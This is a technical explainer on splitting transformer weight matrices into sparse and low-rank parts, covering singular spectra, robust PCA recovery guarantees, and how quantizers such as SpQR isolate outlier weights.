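# Sparse-plus-low-rank decomposition of transformer weights: separating outlier entries from dominant spectral components

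## Background: outlier entries, singular values and three ways to split a weight matrix

A transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models, holds nearly all of its learned parameters in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers that multiply the vectors passing through the network. Sparse-plus-low-rank decomposition approximates such a matrix by the sum of two simpler ones. The sparse part S is zero in most positions and holds some individual weights. The low-rank part L is a sum of a few rank-one matrices, each of which is a column vector times a row vector. Robust PCA (robust principal component analysis) is the statistical problem of recovering two such parts from their sum. Engineers who compress language models have adopted it because trained weight matrices seem to contain both a few entries far larger or more sensitive than the rest and a few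 directions along which the matrix acts far more strongly than along others. It is less settled whether the two can be separated cleanly in a real model, or whether they serve different functions there.

### Linear layers and singular values

A transformer consists of a stack of near-identical blocks. *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026) lists the linear layers in each block. In attention, the step where each token's vector draws on the vectors of other tokens, three projections produce queries, keys and values (Q, K and V), and an output projection (O) maps the result back. The other half of the block, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately with up, gate and down projections, though some older models have no gate. Each of these layers computes y = Wx, sometimes plus a constant. Row i of W produces output coordinate i, and column j multiplies input coordinate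 j. In LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the query matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million weights.

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms, W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. The vectors vᵢ are perpendicular input directions of length one, and the uᵢ are perpendicular output directions of length one. The matrix maps each vᵢ to uᵢ scaled by the singular value σᵢ. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values. A trained weight matrix usually has full rank or close to it, so "low-rank" in this field nearly always refers to an approximation that keeps the r largest terms and drops the rest, which gives the closest matrix of rank r. A rank-64 approximation of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 524,288 numbers to store, about 3% of the original.

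Before training, the entries of W are random, and random matrix theory predicts the spectrum closely. The singular values fill a continuous band, called the bulk, whose shape follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. For an m by n matrix (m ≤ n) whose entries have standard deviation s, *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) gives the edges of the band as s√n(1 ± √(m/n)). For a square matrix, the band runs from 0 to 2s√n. Training pushes some singular values out of this band. In a small network with three hidden layers, *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) found that most singular values still followed a slightly modified Marchenko–Pastur curve after training, and that the learned information was in relatively few large ones. A singular value well above the bulk, together with its pair of singular vectors, is called a singular spike.

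### One large entry against a spread spike

A large entry and a large singular value are different properties of a matrix, as a small calculation shows. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation s = 0.02, the bulk of the singular values ends near 2s√n = 2 × 0.02 × 64 = 2.56.

If one entry is changed to 0.2, or 10s, it becomes a clear entrywise outlier, since the largest of 16.8 million Gaussian draws would normally be about 5.5s. But it does not stand out in the spectrum. Changing one entry amounts to adding a rank-one matrix of strength about 0.2, and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) proved in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* that such an addition moves the top singular value only if its strength exceeds a threshold. For a large square Gaussian matrix, with singular values and the strength θ of the addition both measured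 in units of s√n (here 1.28), the largest singular value stays at the bulk edge, 2, if θ is 1 or less, and moves out to θ + 1/θ if θ exceeds 1. The altered entry has θ of about 0.16. A single entry would have to exceed 1.28, or 64 standard deviations, to move the largest singular value.

If we restore that entry and add a rank-one matrix of strength 3.84 whose singular vectors spread evenly over all coordinates, then θ = 3 and the top singular value is 3⅓ × 1.28, or about 4.27, far outside the bulk. The same theory gives a squared overlap of 1 − 1/θ², about 0.89, between the observed singular vectors and the added ones, so the decomposition recovers the direction well. But each entry changes by only 3.84/4,096, or about 0.0009, which is a twentieth of s. This raises the standard deviation of the entries by about a tenth of one per cent, so no threshold on individual weights would find the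 added matrix.

An intermediate case matters for trained models. Shifting every entry of a single row up or down by 0.06 (3s) adds a rank-one matrix of strength 0.06 × 64 = 3.84, which produces the same spike at 4.27. It also produces about 650 entries beyond 4s in that row, where we would expect none or one by chance.

| Change to the Gaussian matrix | Size of each changed entry's shift | Rank-one strength | Largest singular value |
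|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.56 |
| One entry set to 0.2 | about 0.2 (10s) | about 0.2 | 2.56 |
| Spread spike | 0.0009 (0.05s) | 3.84 | 4.27 |
| One row shifted | 0.06 (3s) | 3.84 | 4.27 |

The shifted row is both sparse, affecting 0.02% of the matrix, and low-rank, so it could be assigned to either part. The recovery theorems of robust PCA exclude such cases by requiring incoherence, which means that the singular vectors are spread over many coordinates.

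### What trained matrices contain

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, looked for both kinds of outlier in the attention matrices of pretrained transformers. They flagged every entry beyond four standard deviations of its own matrix. In the query matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, they removed 883,337 such entries over 32 layers, or 0.16% of the weights. Gaussian matrices of that size would have about 34,000. (Another table in the paper gives 49,133 for the same matrices, but that figure matches the paper's count of spectral outliers, so it appears to be an error.) The outliers form bands along rows in Q and along columns in O, so many of them resemble a shifted row more than a lone weight. Dewage and colleagues consider these bands more important than isolated entries, some of which occur by chance.

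Dewage and colleagues' spectral counts need more care because of how they estimate the noise. They report an average of 1,535 singular values above the bulk edge in each LLaMA-3-8B query matrix, holding 90% of the sum of squared singular values. That is more than a third of the spectrum, not "a few" directions. For a square matrix, they take half the median squared singular value as the variance. Applying that estimate to the pure Gaussian matrix above, with the usual edge at four times the variance, puts the singular-value cutoff near 1.46 instead of 2.56. About 31% of the singular values, or nearly 1,300, would then count as outliers and hold some 72% of the sum of squares, even though the matrix contains nothing learned. Dewage and colleagues also call the threshold approximate, but for a different reason. Trained spectra often have heavy tails where the Marchenko–Pastur law has a sharp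 edge.

Staats and colleagues calculated the edge from the variance of all the entries in a matrix. This errs in the other direction, because spikes inflate the variance and push the edge up. In Llama-3.1-8B and in Pythia, a smaller open model, they found clear spikes in the query, key and value matrices but no significant ones in the attention output matrix. Dewage and colleagues counted 1,490 spikes per layer in the output matrices of the closely related LLaMA-3-8B. The different cutoffs probably explain much of the gap, so a spike count means little unless the cutoff is also reported.

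The spectrum outside the spikes also contains some signal. Staats and colleagues compared singular vectors with the main directions of variation in each layer's inputs. The singular vectors for the spikes lined up with those directions, but in several MLP matrices, so did the vectors for some of the smallest singular values. An approximation that keeps only the largest terms discards the smallest ones first.

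### Pruning, quantization and how engineers measure the damage

Pruning sets weights to zero, ideally those that matter least, to reduce the model's storage and arithmetic. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. The simplest scheme described in *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (Rakka, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2025) sets a step size Δ equal to the largest absolute weight divided by 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1, where b is the number of bits. It then rounds w/Δ to the nearest integer for each weight w, and multiplying that integer by Δ recovers an approximate weight.

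The largest weight therefore sets the precision of all the others. At 4 bits, Δ is the largest absolute weight divided by 7. In the Gaussian matrix without its outlier, the largest weight is about 0.11, so Δ is about 0.016 and roughly 30% of the weights round to zero. Adding the single entry of 0.2 raises Δ to 0.029, which is more than the standard deviation of the weights, and about 52% of them round to zero. This one weight in 16.8 million roughly triples the squared rounding error. The spread spike barely changes Δ. In practice, quantizers limit the harm by computing a separate step for each row or small group of weights, though an outlier still increases the rounding error within its own group.

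Most of these methods work on a finished model without retraining it. Many use calibration data, a small sample of text run through the model to record the inputs each layer receives. *SpQR* (Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues, 2023) used 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens to analyze LLaMA-65B. With calibration data, a method can estimate which weights are sensitive rather than just large. A small weight can be sensitive if it multiplies large inputs and no other weight can compensate for its rounding error. Rounding causes no error in a large weight that already lies on a grid point.

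The usual measure of harm is perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token on held-out text. A model with a perplexity of 12 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 12 tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and values are comparable only on the same text split into the same tokens.

### From outlier activations to outlier weights

Engineers found outliers in the activations, the vectors that flow between layers, before they started looking for them in the weights. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tried to run large models in 8-bit arithmetic and found that standard methods broke down as models grew. At 13 billion parameters, the simplest 8-bit scheme raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, making the model worse than an 8-bit model half its size.

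They traced the failure to a handful of hidden-state dimensions with values up to 20 times larger than elsewhere. They counted a dimension as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. Models of up to 13 billion parameters had no more than seven such dimensions, yet a 2,048-token sequence could contain 150,000 outlier values. Setting these dimensions, about 0.1% of all input features, to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while removing as many random features raised it by about 0.1%. Multiplying the outlier dimensions in 16-bit precision and everything else in 8-bit brought the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity back to 12.45.

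Outlier features belong to the input x, not the matrix W, so this evidence doesn't show that the weights contain outliers. But a large input coordinate amplifies any error in the column of W that multiplies it, which suggests checking those columns first. Dettmers and colleagues looked for sensitive weights in *SpQR* and found that some highly sensitive columns correlated with the known outlier features. They also found sensitive stretches of single rows, whole attention heads and scattered individual weights that did not correlate with those features. Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2024), in *SqueezeLLM*, looked at magnitude alone and found that about 99.9% of the weights in LLaMA-7B layers lie within about a tenth of the full range, so removing the remaining 0.1% would shrink the range about tenfold.

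### Three ways to split a weight matrix

In response to these findings, published methods split a weight matrix into different sums of matrices. *GPTQ-intrinsic LoRA* (2026) presents the main forms together: low-rank plus sparse, low-precision plus sparse, and low-precision plus low-rank.

The sparse plus low-rank split, W ≈ S + L, has the same form as robust PCA, and *OATS* (2024) applied it to large transformers. In the worked example, S can store the lone entry as one value and a position, whereas L would need a whole rank-one term of 8,192 numbers. L can store the spread spike in the same 8,192 numbers, whereas S would need all 16.8 million entries. The Gaussian bulk fits neither part, because its best rank-256 approximation captures only about 21% of its sum of squares and the remainder is not sparse. A trained matrix has more structure, but the split still leaves a remainder that the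 method must either discard or store in S.

The sparse plus dense quantized split, W ≈ S + Q, also called dense-and-sparse, keeps a small share of weights at high precision and quantizes the rest. SpQR keeps around 1% of weights at 16 bits and stores the others at 3 or 4, and SqueezeLLM reports results with 0.45% held out. The split does not assume that the remainder is low-rank. Removing the 0.2 entry from the Gaussian matrix leaves a full-rank Gaussian matrix with its bulk intact, and if the spread spike had been there too, it would have stayed in Q. The names can be confusing, partly because earlier work used a sparse and dense split for attention maps (the tables of how much each token attends to each other token), which are often close to low-rank. For weights, SqueezeLLM requires only that the dense remainder have a narrow range. When SpQR or SqueezeLLM preserves a model's perplexity,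 that is evidence about rounding error, not about the rank of the remainder.

The quantized plus low-rank split, W ≈ Q + L, has no sparse part. In *LQ-LoRA* (2023), the low-rank part captures high-variance directions, which makes the remainder easier to quantize. At 3 bits and rank 64, the combination has a smaller error than quantization alone. *Compressing Large Language Models using Low Rank and Low Precision Decomposition* (2024) also stores the low-rank factors at reduced precision, with ranks of 64, 128 and 256. Neither part suits a lone large entry, which either stays in Q, where it makes the quantization grid coarser for its neighbours, or uses up one of the few ranks in L.

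## Robust PCA: when a sparse part and a low-rank part can be told apart

Splitting an n by n matrix into a sparse part S and a low-rank part L means finding 2n² unknown entries from n² numbers. Adding any nonzero matrix H to S and subtracting it from L leaves the sum unchanged, so a split is meaningful only if every such change makes S less sparse or raises the rank of L. Statisticians worked out conditions under which this holds around 2009, with applications such as video and face images in mind rather than neural networks.

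### Two cases with no right answer

Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, consider a matrix with a one in the top left corner and zeros everywhere else. This matrix is both sparse and rank one, so it could belong to either part. The ambiguity can remain when the matrix has other nonzero entries. Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, point out that if the true low-rank part L has a single nonzero entry, moving that entry into the sparse part S and setting L to zero gives another valid decomposition.

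The opposite problem occurs when S has low rank. Suppose the nonzero entries of S all lie in the first column and exactly cancel the first column of L. The first column of the sum is then zero, and the sum can have the same rank as L. A solver would reasonably return the whole sum as the low-rank part and zero as the sparse part. No method could do better, because the data contain no information about the cancelled column.

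Any guarantee of separating the low-rank part L from the sparse part S needs assumptions about both. The singular vectors of L must be spread over many coordinates (the incoherence condition), and the nonzero entries of S must not be concentrated in a few rows or columns.

### Principal Component Pursuit

Searching directly for the sparsest S and the lowest-rank L is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that does it efficiently for every matrix. Candès and colleagues replace the two counts with two sums. In place of the rank they use the nuclear norm ‖L‖\*, the sum of the singular values of L. In place of the number of nonzero entries they use the l1 norm ‖S‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in S. Principal Component Pursuit (PCP) is then the problem

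minimize ‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M,

where M is the observed matrix and λ sets the price of the sparse part relative to the low-rank part. The problem is convex, so it has no false local minima. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had proposed the same program a few months earlier, but their analysis left the user to search for a suitable λ. Candès and colleagues fix it at 1/√n for an n by n matrix, and at one over the square root of the longer side for a rectangular one.

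The robust PCA solver alternates between updating the low-rank part L and the sparse part S of a matrix M. To update L, it subtracts the current S from M, computes the singular values of the result, lowers each by a fixed amount, and drops any that would fall below zero. To update S, it subtracts the new L from M and shrinks the magnitude of each entry in the same way. Both steps also use a correction matrix, which accumulates the remaining difference between M and L + S and drives that difference to zero. The singular value decomposition in each round takes most of the computing time. OATS later applied a related alternating method to language models.

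### What an entry, a spike and a row cost

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, λ is 1/64. We can see how PCP treats simple structures by computing its objective with each structure placed entirely in L and then entirely in S.

A single entry of size a has one nonzero singular value, also a. Its penalty is a in L and a/64 in S, so it goes to S. A fully spread spike of strength θ has one nonzero singular value, θ, and each of its 16.8 million entries has size θ/4,096. The absolute values of these entries add up to 4,096θ, so the spike's penalty is θ in L and 64θ in S, and it goes to L. A row of 4,096 equal entries b has one nonzero singular value, b√4,096 = 64b. Its absolute values add up to 4,096b, so its penalty is 64b in both L and S.

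| Structure | Cost in L | Cost in S | Same costs for the sizes used in the background | Cheaper part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry a | a | a/64 | 0.2 in L, 0.003 in S | S |
| Fully spread spike θ | θ | 64θ | 3.84 in L, 246 in S | L |
| One row of equal entries b | 64b | 64b | 3.84 in L, 3.84 in S | neither |

The two options tie exactly, and so do mixtures of them. For example, putting a quarter of each entry in L and the rest in S also gives an objective value of 64b. PCP therefore has infinitely many optimal solutions for this matrix. A λ slightly above 1/64 puts the row in L, and one slightly below puts it in S.

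Small changes to the row break the tie, as small changes to λ do. If the entries vary in size, the penalty is smaller in S. For a row of Gaussian entries, it is about 80% of the penalty in L. If only k entries are nonzero and all equal b, the penalty is b√k in L and kb/64 in S, so S has the smaller penalty until the row is full. Two identical full rows of equal entries have a smaller penalty in L, about 91b compared with 128b in S. In a rectangular matrix, a full line of equal entries has the same penalty in L and S if it runs along the longer side, but a smaller penalty in S if it runs along the shorter side.

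In trained weights, many of the outliers form bands along rows or columns. Whether a solver assigns such a band to the sparse or the low-rank part may depend on λ and on how even the band is, neither of which has much to do with what the weights do in the model.

### The recovery theorem

Candès and colleagues measure incoherence with a parameter μ. Let U and V hold the left and right singular vectors of L, and let r be its rank. The squared length of each row of U and of V must be at most μr/n, and the largest entry of UVᵀ in absolute value must be at most √(μr)/n. A fully spread spike satisfies both bounds with μ = 1, the smallest possible value. When n is 4,096, the full row of equal entries needs μ = 4,096 because one of its singular vectors has only one nonzero entry. The single entry needs μ = 4,096², about 16.8 million, to satisfy the bound on UVᵀ.

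Their theorem then supposes that an n by n matrix is exactly L₀ + S₀, with L₀ incoherent and with the m nonzero positions of S₀ drawn uniformly at random. PCP with λ = 1/√n returns exactly L₀ and S₀, with probability at least 1 − cn⁻¹⁰ for a constant c, provided that

rank(L₀) ≤ ρᵣ n / (μ (log n)²) and m ≤ ρₛ n².

Here ρᵣ and ρₛ are positive constants that do not depend on n. As the matrix grows, the corrupted share of its entries can therefore stay fixed, and the rank can grow almost in proportion to n.

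These conditions do not restrict the sizes of the nonzero entries of S₀, so the theorem covers both very large and very small ones. S therefore holds whatever does not fit the low-rank pattern, which is not necessarily the largest weights. It may include a weight of ordinary size at a position where L is large.

Random positions matter in the proof by Candès and colleagues, which shows that a split is optimal by constructing a single matrix Y that satisfies requirements from both parts. At the nonzero positions of S₀, Y must equal λ times the sign of the entry, and elsewhere its entries must be smaller than λ in absolute value. Y must also equal UVᵀ plus a matrix W that acts only outside the row and column spaces of L₀ and whose singular values are all below 1. This form keeps every singular value of Y at or below 1.

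A suitable Y is easy to find when the signs are scattered. If 1% of the entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix are nonzero, with random positions and signs, the largest singular value of the sign matrix is at most about 25.6, according to the bound that Candès and colleagues use. Multiplying by λ gives 0.4, well below the limit of 1. If about the same number of nonzero entries are all positive and fill 41 complete rows, the largest singular value rises to about 410, and multiplying by λ gives 6.4. No suitable Y exists in that case, so PCP cannot return those rows as the sparse part.

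The constants make the theorem hard to apply to a matrix of a given size. For n = 4,096, even with perfect spread (μ = 1) and ρᵣ equal to 1, the theorem would cover ranks only up to n/(log n)², or about 59, slightly less than the 64 that LQ-LoRA uses. The limit is much lower when the spread is less even. For a rank-100 matrix generated from Gaussian factors with n = 2,000, μ is roughly 27 and the permitted rank is about 1.3ρᵣ.

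Yet PCP succeeded on such matrices in simulations by Candès and colleagues. With n = 2,000, rank 100 and 10% of the entries corrupted, it returned the correct rank, the correct number of nonzero entries in the sparse part (400,000) and a relative error in L of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. With n = 400, PCP appeared to succeed over a broader range of ranks and densities when every corrupted entry had the same sign as the corresponding entry of L than when the signs were random, even though matching signs might seem to make the two parts harder to separate. The simulations are the better guide to what PCP can do, but only for matrices constructed by adding a sparse part to a low-rank part.

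### Guarantees for fixed positions

Chandrasekaran and colleagues define one number for each part, without assuming any randomness. For the sparse part S, κ(S) is the largest singular value of any matrix that is nonzero only where S is and has no entry larger than 1 in absolute value. For the low-rank part L, consider sums of two matrices, one with its columns in the column space of L and the other with its rows in the row space of L. ξ(L) is the largest entry, in absolute value, that such a sum can have when its largest singular value is at most 1. A small κ(S) means that the sparse positions cannot produce a strong singular direction, and a small ξ(L) means that the singular directions of L cannot produce a large entry.

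If κ(S) × ξ(L) is below 1/6, PCP recovers both parts exactly for a range of λ. For every nonzero matrix M, κ(M) × ξ(M) is provably at least 1, so no matrix can be both a good S and a good L. The full row is neither, since it has κ = 64 and ξ = 1.

Candès and colleagues quote a simpler corollary of the condition. The number of nonzero entries in the fullest column of S, multiplied by √(μr/n), must be below 1/12. At n = 4,096, rank one and perfect incoherence, the square root is 1/64, so the fullest column can have at most 5 nonzero entries. SpQR isolates roughly 1% of the weights, which is about 41 per column on average. The limit shrinks as the rank grows, and from rank 29 onwards the corollary applies only if S has no nonzero entries.

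PCP may still succeed with 41 nonzero entries per column, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers*, Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2010) also do not assume that the nonzero positions are random, but they measure the crowding of S and the spread of L jointly and obtain a much weaker requirement. Their condition holds, and recovery is exact, when S has 41 nonzero entries in every row and column, L is rank-one and fully spread, and λ = 1/64. If λ can be chosen freely, even the simplified version of their condition allows 273 nonzero entries per row and column.

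| Guarantee at n = 4,096, full spread | Positions of nonzero entries | Limit at rank 1 | Limit at rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, corollary | any | 5 per column | none |
| Hsu and colleagues, simplified condition | any | 273 per row and column | 4 per row and column |
| Candès and colleagues | random | a fixed share of all entries, constant not stated | same, if the rank condition holds |

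Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is still worse than the random-position result by a factor of roughly the rank. At rank 64, which is small for model compression, their simplified condition covers about 0.1% of the entries. None of the guarantees for arbitrary positions covers a full row, because a full row puts 4,096 nonzero entries in one line.

### What ordinary PCA does with a sparse part

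A cheaper alternative would be to skip PCP, compute the singular value decomposition of the whole matrix and take its top components as L. Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2025), in *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference*, work out when this finds the right direction. They add a rank-one signal of strength θ to a large symmetric matrix that has only a few nonzero entries in each row, and they ask when the top eigenvector lines up with the signal. (For a symmetric matrix, the eigenvectors are also singular vectors.)

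With dense Gaussian noise, the signal's eigenvalue leaves the bulk at the same signal strength at which the top eigenvector begins to align with the signal. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi describe this single threshold. Adomaityte and colleagues find that sparse noise with a nonzero mean can split it into two. The signal's eigenvalue leaves the bulk at a strength θ_b, but the top eigenvector aligns with the signal only above a larger strength, θ_crit. Between θ_b and θ_crit, the signal appears as the second-largest eigenvalue, and the largest comes from the sparse noise.

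For noise with exactly c ones in each row, and a signal whose coordinates have variance 1, their formulas are exact in the limit of large matrices:

θ_b = (c − 2)/√(c − 1) and θ_crit = c(c − 2)/(c − 1).

With c = 4, the signal's eigenvalue leaves the bulk at θ = 1.15 and becomes the largest at θ = 2.67, where the squared overlap between the top eigenvector and the signal jumps from 0 to 0.6. Before that jump, the second eigenvector already carried the signal, so anyone looking only at the top component would have missed it. The signal ranked second because every row of the noise sums to 4, which gives the noise matrix an eigenvalue of 4 with an eigenvector spread evenly over all coordinates.

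The effect grows with the number of entries. At 41 ones per row, θ_b is about 6.2 and θ_crit about 40. By contrast, the condition of Hsu and colleagues guarantees that PCP recovers a fully spread signal of any strength from a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with 41 ones in each row and column. So PCP has a large advantage over ordinary PCA when the model holds exactly. A singular spike alone does not prove that a matrix contains a separate low-rank part, because many scattered entries with the same sign can also produce one.

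Adomaityte and colleagues mention compressing language models as one motive for studying this problem, but caution that real network weights have additional structure and are far more complex. They describe their model as a first step that needs further analysis for each architecture. One obvious difference is that outlier weights can have either sign, whereas the gap between the thresholds comes from noise with a nonzero mean. For zero-centred Gaussian entries, Adomaityte and colleagues observe a different problem, in which the top eigenvector concentrates on the rows with the most nonzero entries.

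### Adding a dense bulk

PCP requires L + S to equal M exactly, so it cannot separate out small errors that affect every entry. *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2010) adds a third term for these errors, assuming M = L₀ + S₀ + Z₀, where Z₀ can be any matrix whose Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most δ. It minimizes the same objective as PCP, but requires only that the Frobenius norm of M − L − S be at most δ.

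Under the same conditions as the PCP theorem, they prove that the combined Frobenius error in L and S is at most (8√5 n + √2)δ. This bound shrinks in proportion to the noise, which is what they mean by stable. But for n = 4,096, the multiplier is about 73,000. The Gaussian bulk from the earlier example, with standard deviation 0.02, has a Frobenius norm of about 82, so the bound is about 6 million. The spread spike we want to recover has a norm of 3.84. To guarantee an error smaller than the spike, the noise in each entry would need a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁸, more than a million times smaller than the bulk's.

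Such a loose bound does not show that Stable PCP fails, and a rough calculation is more informative. Hsu and colleagues also study a version that replaces the limit on the remainder with a penalty, (1/2τ)‖M − L − S‖², where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. At its solution, L keeps only the singular values of M − S above τ, each reduced by τ, and S keeps only the entries of M − L above λτ in magnitude, each shrunk toward zero by λτ.

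For our Gaussian matrix, the bulk ends at 2.56, so τ = 2.56 keeps the bulk out of L and admits the spike at 4.27. With λ = 1/64, the entry threshold is then 0.04, only two standard deviations. About 4.6% of the Gaussian entries exceed it, so S includes about 760,000 weights that are not meaningful outliers. Raising τ to 5.12 would move the entry threshold to four standard deviations, but it would also exclude the spike from L.

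Doubling λ to 1/32 solves the problem in this example. With τ back at 2.56, the entry threshold becomes 0.08, so S holds the outlier of 0.2 and roughly a thousand chance entries, and L holds the spike. But at λ = 1/32 a full row of equal entries adds twice as much to the objective in S as in L, so the change also breaks the earlier tie in favour of L. The default λ needs no tuning only because the theorem behind it assumes that there is no bulk. Candès and colleagues recommend it as a rule of thumb for practical problems and suggest adjusting it when something is already known about the solution.

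The guarantee that Hsu and colleagues give for the penalised version does not help with this example either. Its simplified form requires τ to be at least four times the largest singular value of the noise. Here τ would have to be at least 10.24, which would remove the spike from L completely.

### Trained weights and the assumptions

Candès and colleagues state that their theorem covers only an exactly low-rank L and an exactly sparse S. A trained weight matrix usually has full rank, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that reducing almost any n by n matrix to rank k requires changing (n − k)² entries. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an L of rank 256 would require S to change about 14.7 million of the 16.8 million entries, or 88%. Even an L of rank 2,048 would require S to change a quarter of them. Training may make a matrix somewhat more regular than a generic one, but as long as a random-looking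 bulk remains, the matrix can't be split exactly into sparse and low-rank parts.

The positions of the outliers also fit the assumptions poorly. Based on Dewage and colleagues' count, the query matrices of LLaMA-3-8B average about 27,600 entries beyond four standard deviations, or 6.7 per column. Even if they were spread evenly, that many entries would exceed the corollary's rank-one limit of 5. The entries actually form bands, which undermines the assumption of random positions. The bands may also undermine incoherence, because a strong band along one row pulls a singular vector towards a single coordinate.

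PCP can still separate the two parts when the theorem's assumptions are violated. Candès and colleagues applied it to 200 frames of airport surveillance video, with each frame as one column of the matrix. The moving people formed connected patches, not random pixels, so the theorem did not apply, but PCP still put the static background in L and the pedestrians in S. It needed 806 iterations, whereas the random matrices had needed at most 17 singular value decompositions. Candès and colleagues suggest this may be because real data deviate slightly from the ideal model.

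Anyone can see from those frames whether the pedestrians ended up in S. A query matrix can't be checked this way, because nobody knows what its true sparse and low-rank parts are, or whether it has any. Researchers can measure how closely S + L approximates the weights, or how much perplexity rises, but two quite different splits could score equally well on both. This is the main reason to doubt that robust PCA's theorems are very informative about language models, since they are about recovering parts that already exist.

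Szolnoky (2026), in *D-SLR*, makes the same distinction between recovering hidden parts and approximating a given matrix, and aims only to approximate. His method stores some rows in full and fits a low-rank matrix to the others. He proves that, for whole rows, letting the two parts overlap never lowers the squared error. On embedding tables from language models, which hold one row per token, the method kept half the parameters and changed about a tenth as many of the model's predictions as a truncated singular value decomposition of the same size. At least for compression, it is better to store a full row directly than as a rank-one term, because in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix the row takes 4,096 numbers and the rank-one term takes 8,192.

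Szolnoky's proof does not extend to individual entries, because setting single entries of L to zero generally raises its rank. An entrywise method therefore has to let S and L overlap. Where S has a nonzero entry, L usually has one too, and the original weight is roughly their sum. The entry in S is then a correction to L rather than the weight itself, so deleting S is not the same as setting the outlier weights to zero.

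## SpQR: isolating the weights that quantize badly

SpQR puts a weight in S if rounding that weight would disturb the layer's output too much. The split therefore depends on the quantizer as well as on the matrix, which limits what we can learn about the model from S. Unlike robust PCA, SpQR does not assume that the matrix has a true sparse part to recover.

### The sensitivity score

Dettmers and colleagues define a weight's sensitivity as the smallest possible squared error in the layer's output after that weight is rounded and all the other weights are adjusted to compensate. The adjusted weights need not lie on the quantization grid.

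Each row of W produces its own output coordinate, so the calculation can treat one row at a time. Let the columns of X be the layer's calibration inputs, and let δ be the change to one row of W. The squared output error is ‖δX‖² = δHδᵀ, where H = XXᵀ. Rounding weight j fixes one entry of δ at e = quant(wⱼ) − wⱼ and leaves the rest free. Minimizing the error over the free entries gives

δ = e (H⁻¹)ⱼ / (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ and sⱼ = e² / (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ,

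where (H⁻¹)ⱼ is row j of the inverse, (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ is its diagonal entry and sⱼ is the sensitivity. Up to a factor of 2, H is the Hessian of the output error, meaning its matrix of second derivatives. Dettmers and colleagues print the denominator as 2(XXᵀ)⁻¹, with no index and an extra factor of 2. The form above agrees with the one that Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025) give in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*. The factor does not change the ranking of the weights, but without the index the formula does not yield a single number.

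Suppose a layer has two inputs, each with a mean square of 1, and their product averages 0.9. If rounding changes the first weight by e, shifting the second by −0.9e compensates for most of the error, leaving an average squared output error of 0.19e² per token. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the second weight could not help, and the squared output error would average e² times the mean square of the first input. An input coordinate 20 times larger than the others, like the outlier features in LLM.int8(), would then raise the score 400-fold. The weight's own magnitude affects the score only through the rounding error.

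The score measures damage to one layer's output, not to the model's predictions. (SqueezeLLM instead uses gradients to estimate the effect on the model's loss.)

### GPTQ and the order of the columns

SpQR computes these scores inside GPTQ, a quantizer Frantar and colleagues introduced in 2022. GPTQ rounds the first column of W all at once, uses the formula for δ to adjust the columns it has not yet rounded, and moves on to the next column. Its slower predecessor, OBQ, chose the next weight to round separately for each row, picking the one whose rounding would add the least error. Because GPTQ uses the same order for every row, all the rows can share the same inverse Hessian information, which GPTQ computes only once.

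The fixed order also affects the scores, because only later columns can compensate for an error. In the two-input example, an error of e in the first column adds 0.19e² to the squared output error, but the same error in the second adds the full e² because no free weights remain. Two weights with identical rounding errors and equally large inputs can therefore have very different sensitivities because of their positions alone. By default, SpQR uses a GPTQ option that processes the columns with the largest inputs first, while many other weights can still be adjusted. On LLaMA-65B this made little difference to perplexity.

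### How SpQR selects outliers

SpQR divides each row into groups of typically 8 to 32 consecutive weights, each with its own step size and zero point (the offset of its grid). It fits each group's grid from the smallest weight to the largest, so the step is the group's range divided by 2ᵇ − 1 for b bits. It then computes the group's error with the sensitivity formula. It leaves out one weight at a time, refits the grid to the others and computes the error again. If leaving out a weight reduces the error by more than a threshold τ, SpQR marks that weight as an outlier.

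This test can catch weights whose own sensitivity is zero. Suppose that 15 weights in a group of 16 span the range from −0.04 to 0.04 and the last weight is 0.2. At 3 bits, the step is 0.24/7, or about 0.034. The large weight lies at the end of the grid and has no rounding error, so its sensitivity is zero. But leaving it out shrinks the step to about 0.011, which reduces the squared error of the other 15 weights roughly ninefold. SpQR's outliers therefore include weights that increase the rounding error of others in their group, as well as those with large rounding errors of their own.

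After marking the outliers, SpQR fits the final step size and zero point to the remaining weights. It rounds those weights column by column, and GPTQ adjusts later columns to compensate for the rounding errors. SpQR does not round the outliers, so they create no new errors. At the end, it collects the outliers in a sparse matrix at 16 bits.

A binary search over τ finds the value that gives the desired share of outliers. Dettmers and colleagues kept this share below 1% in their main experiments and found the best share was usually 0.2–0.5%.

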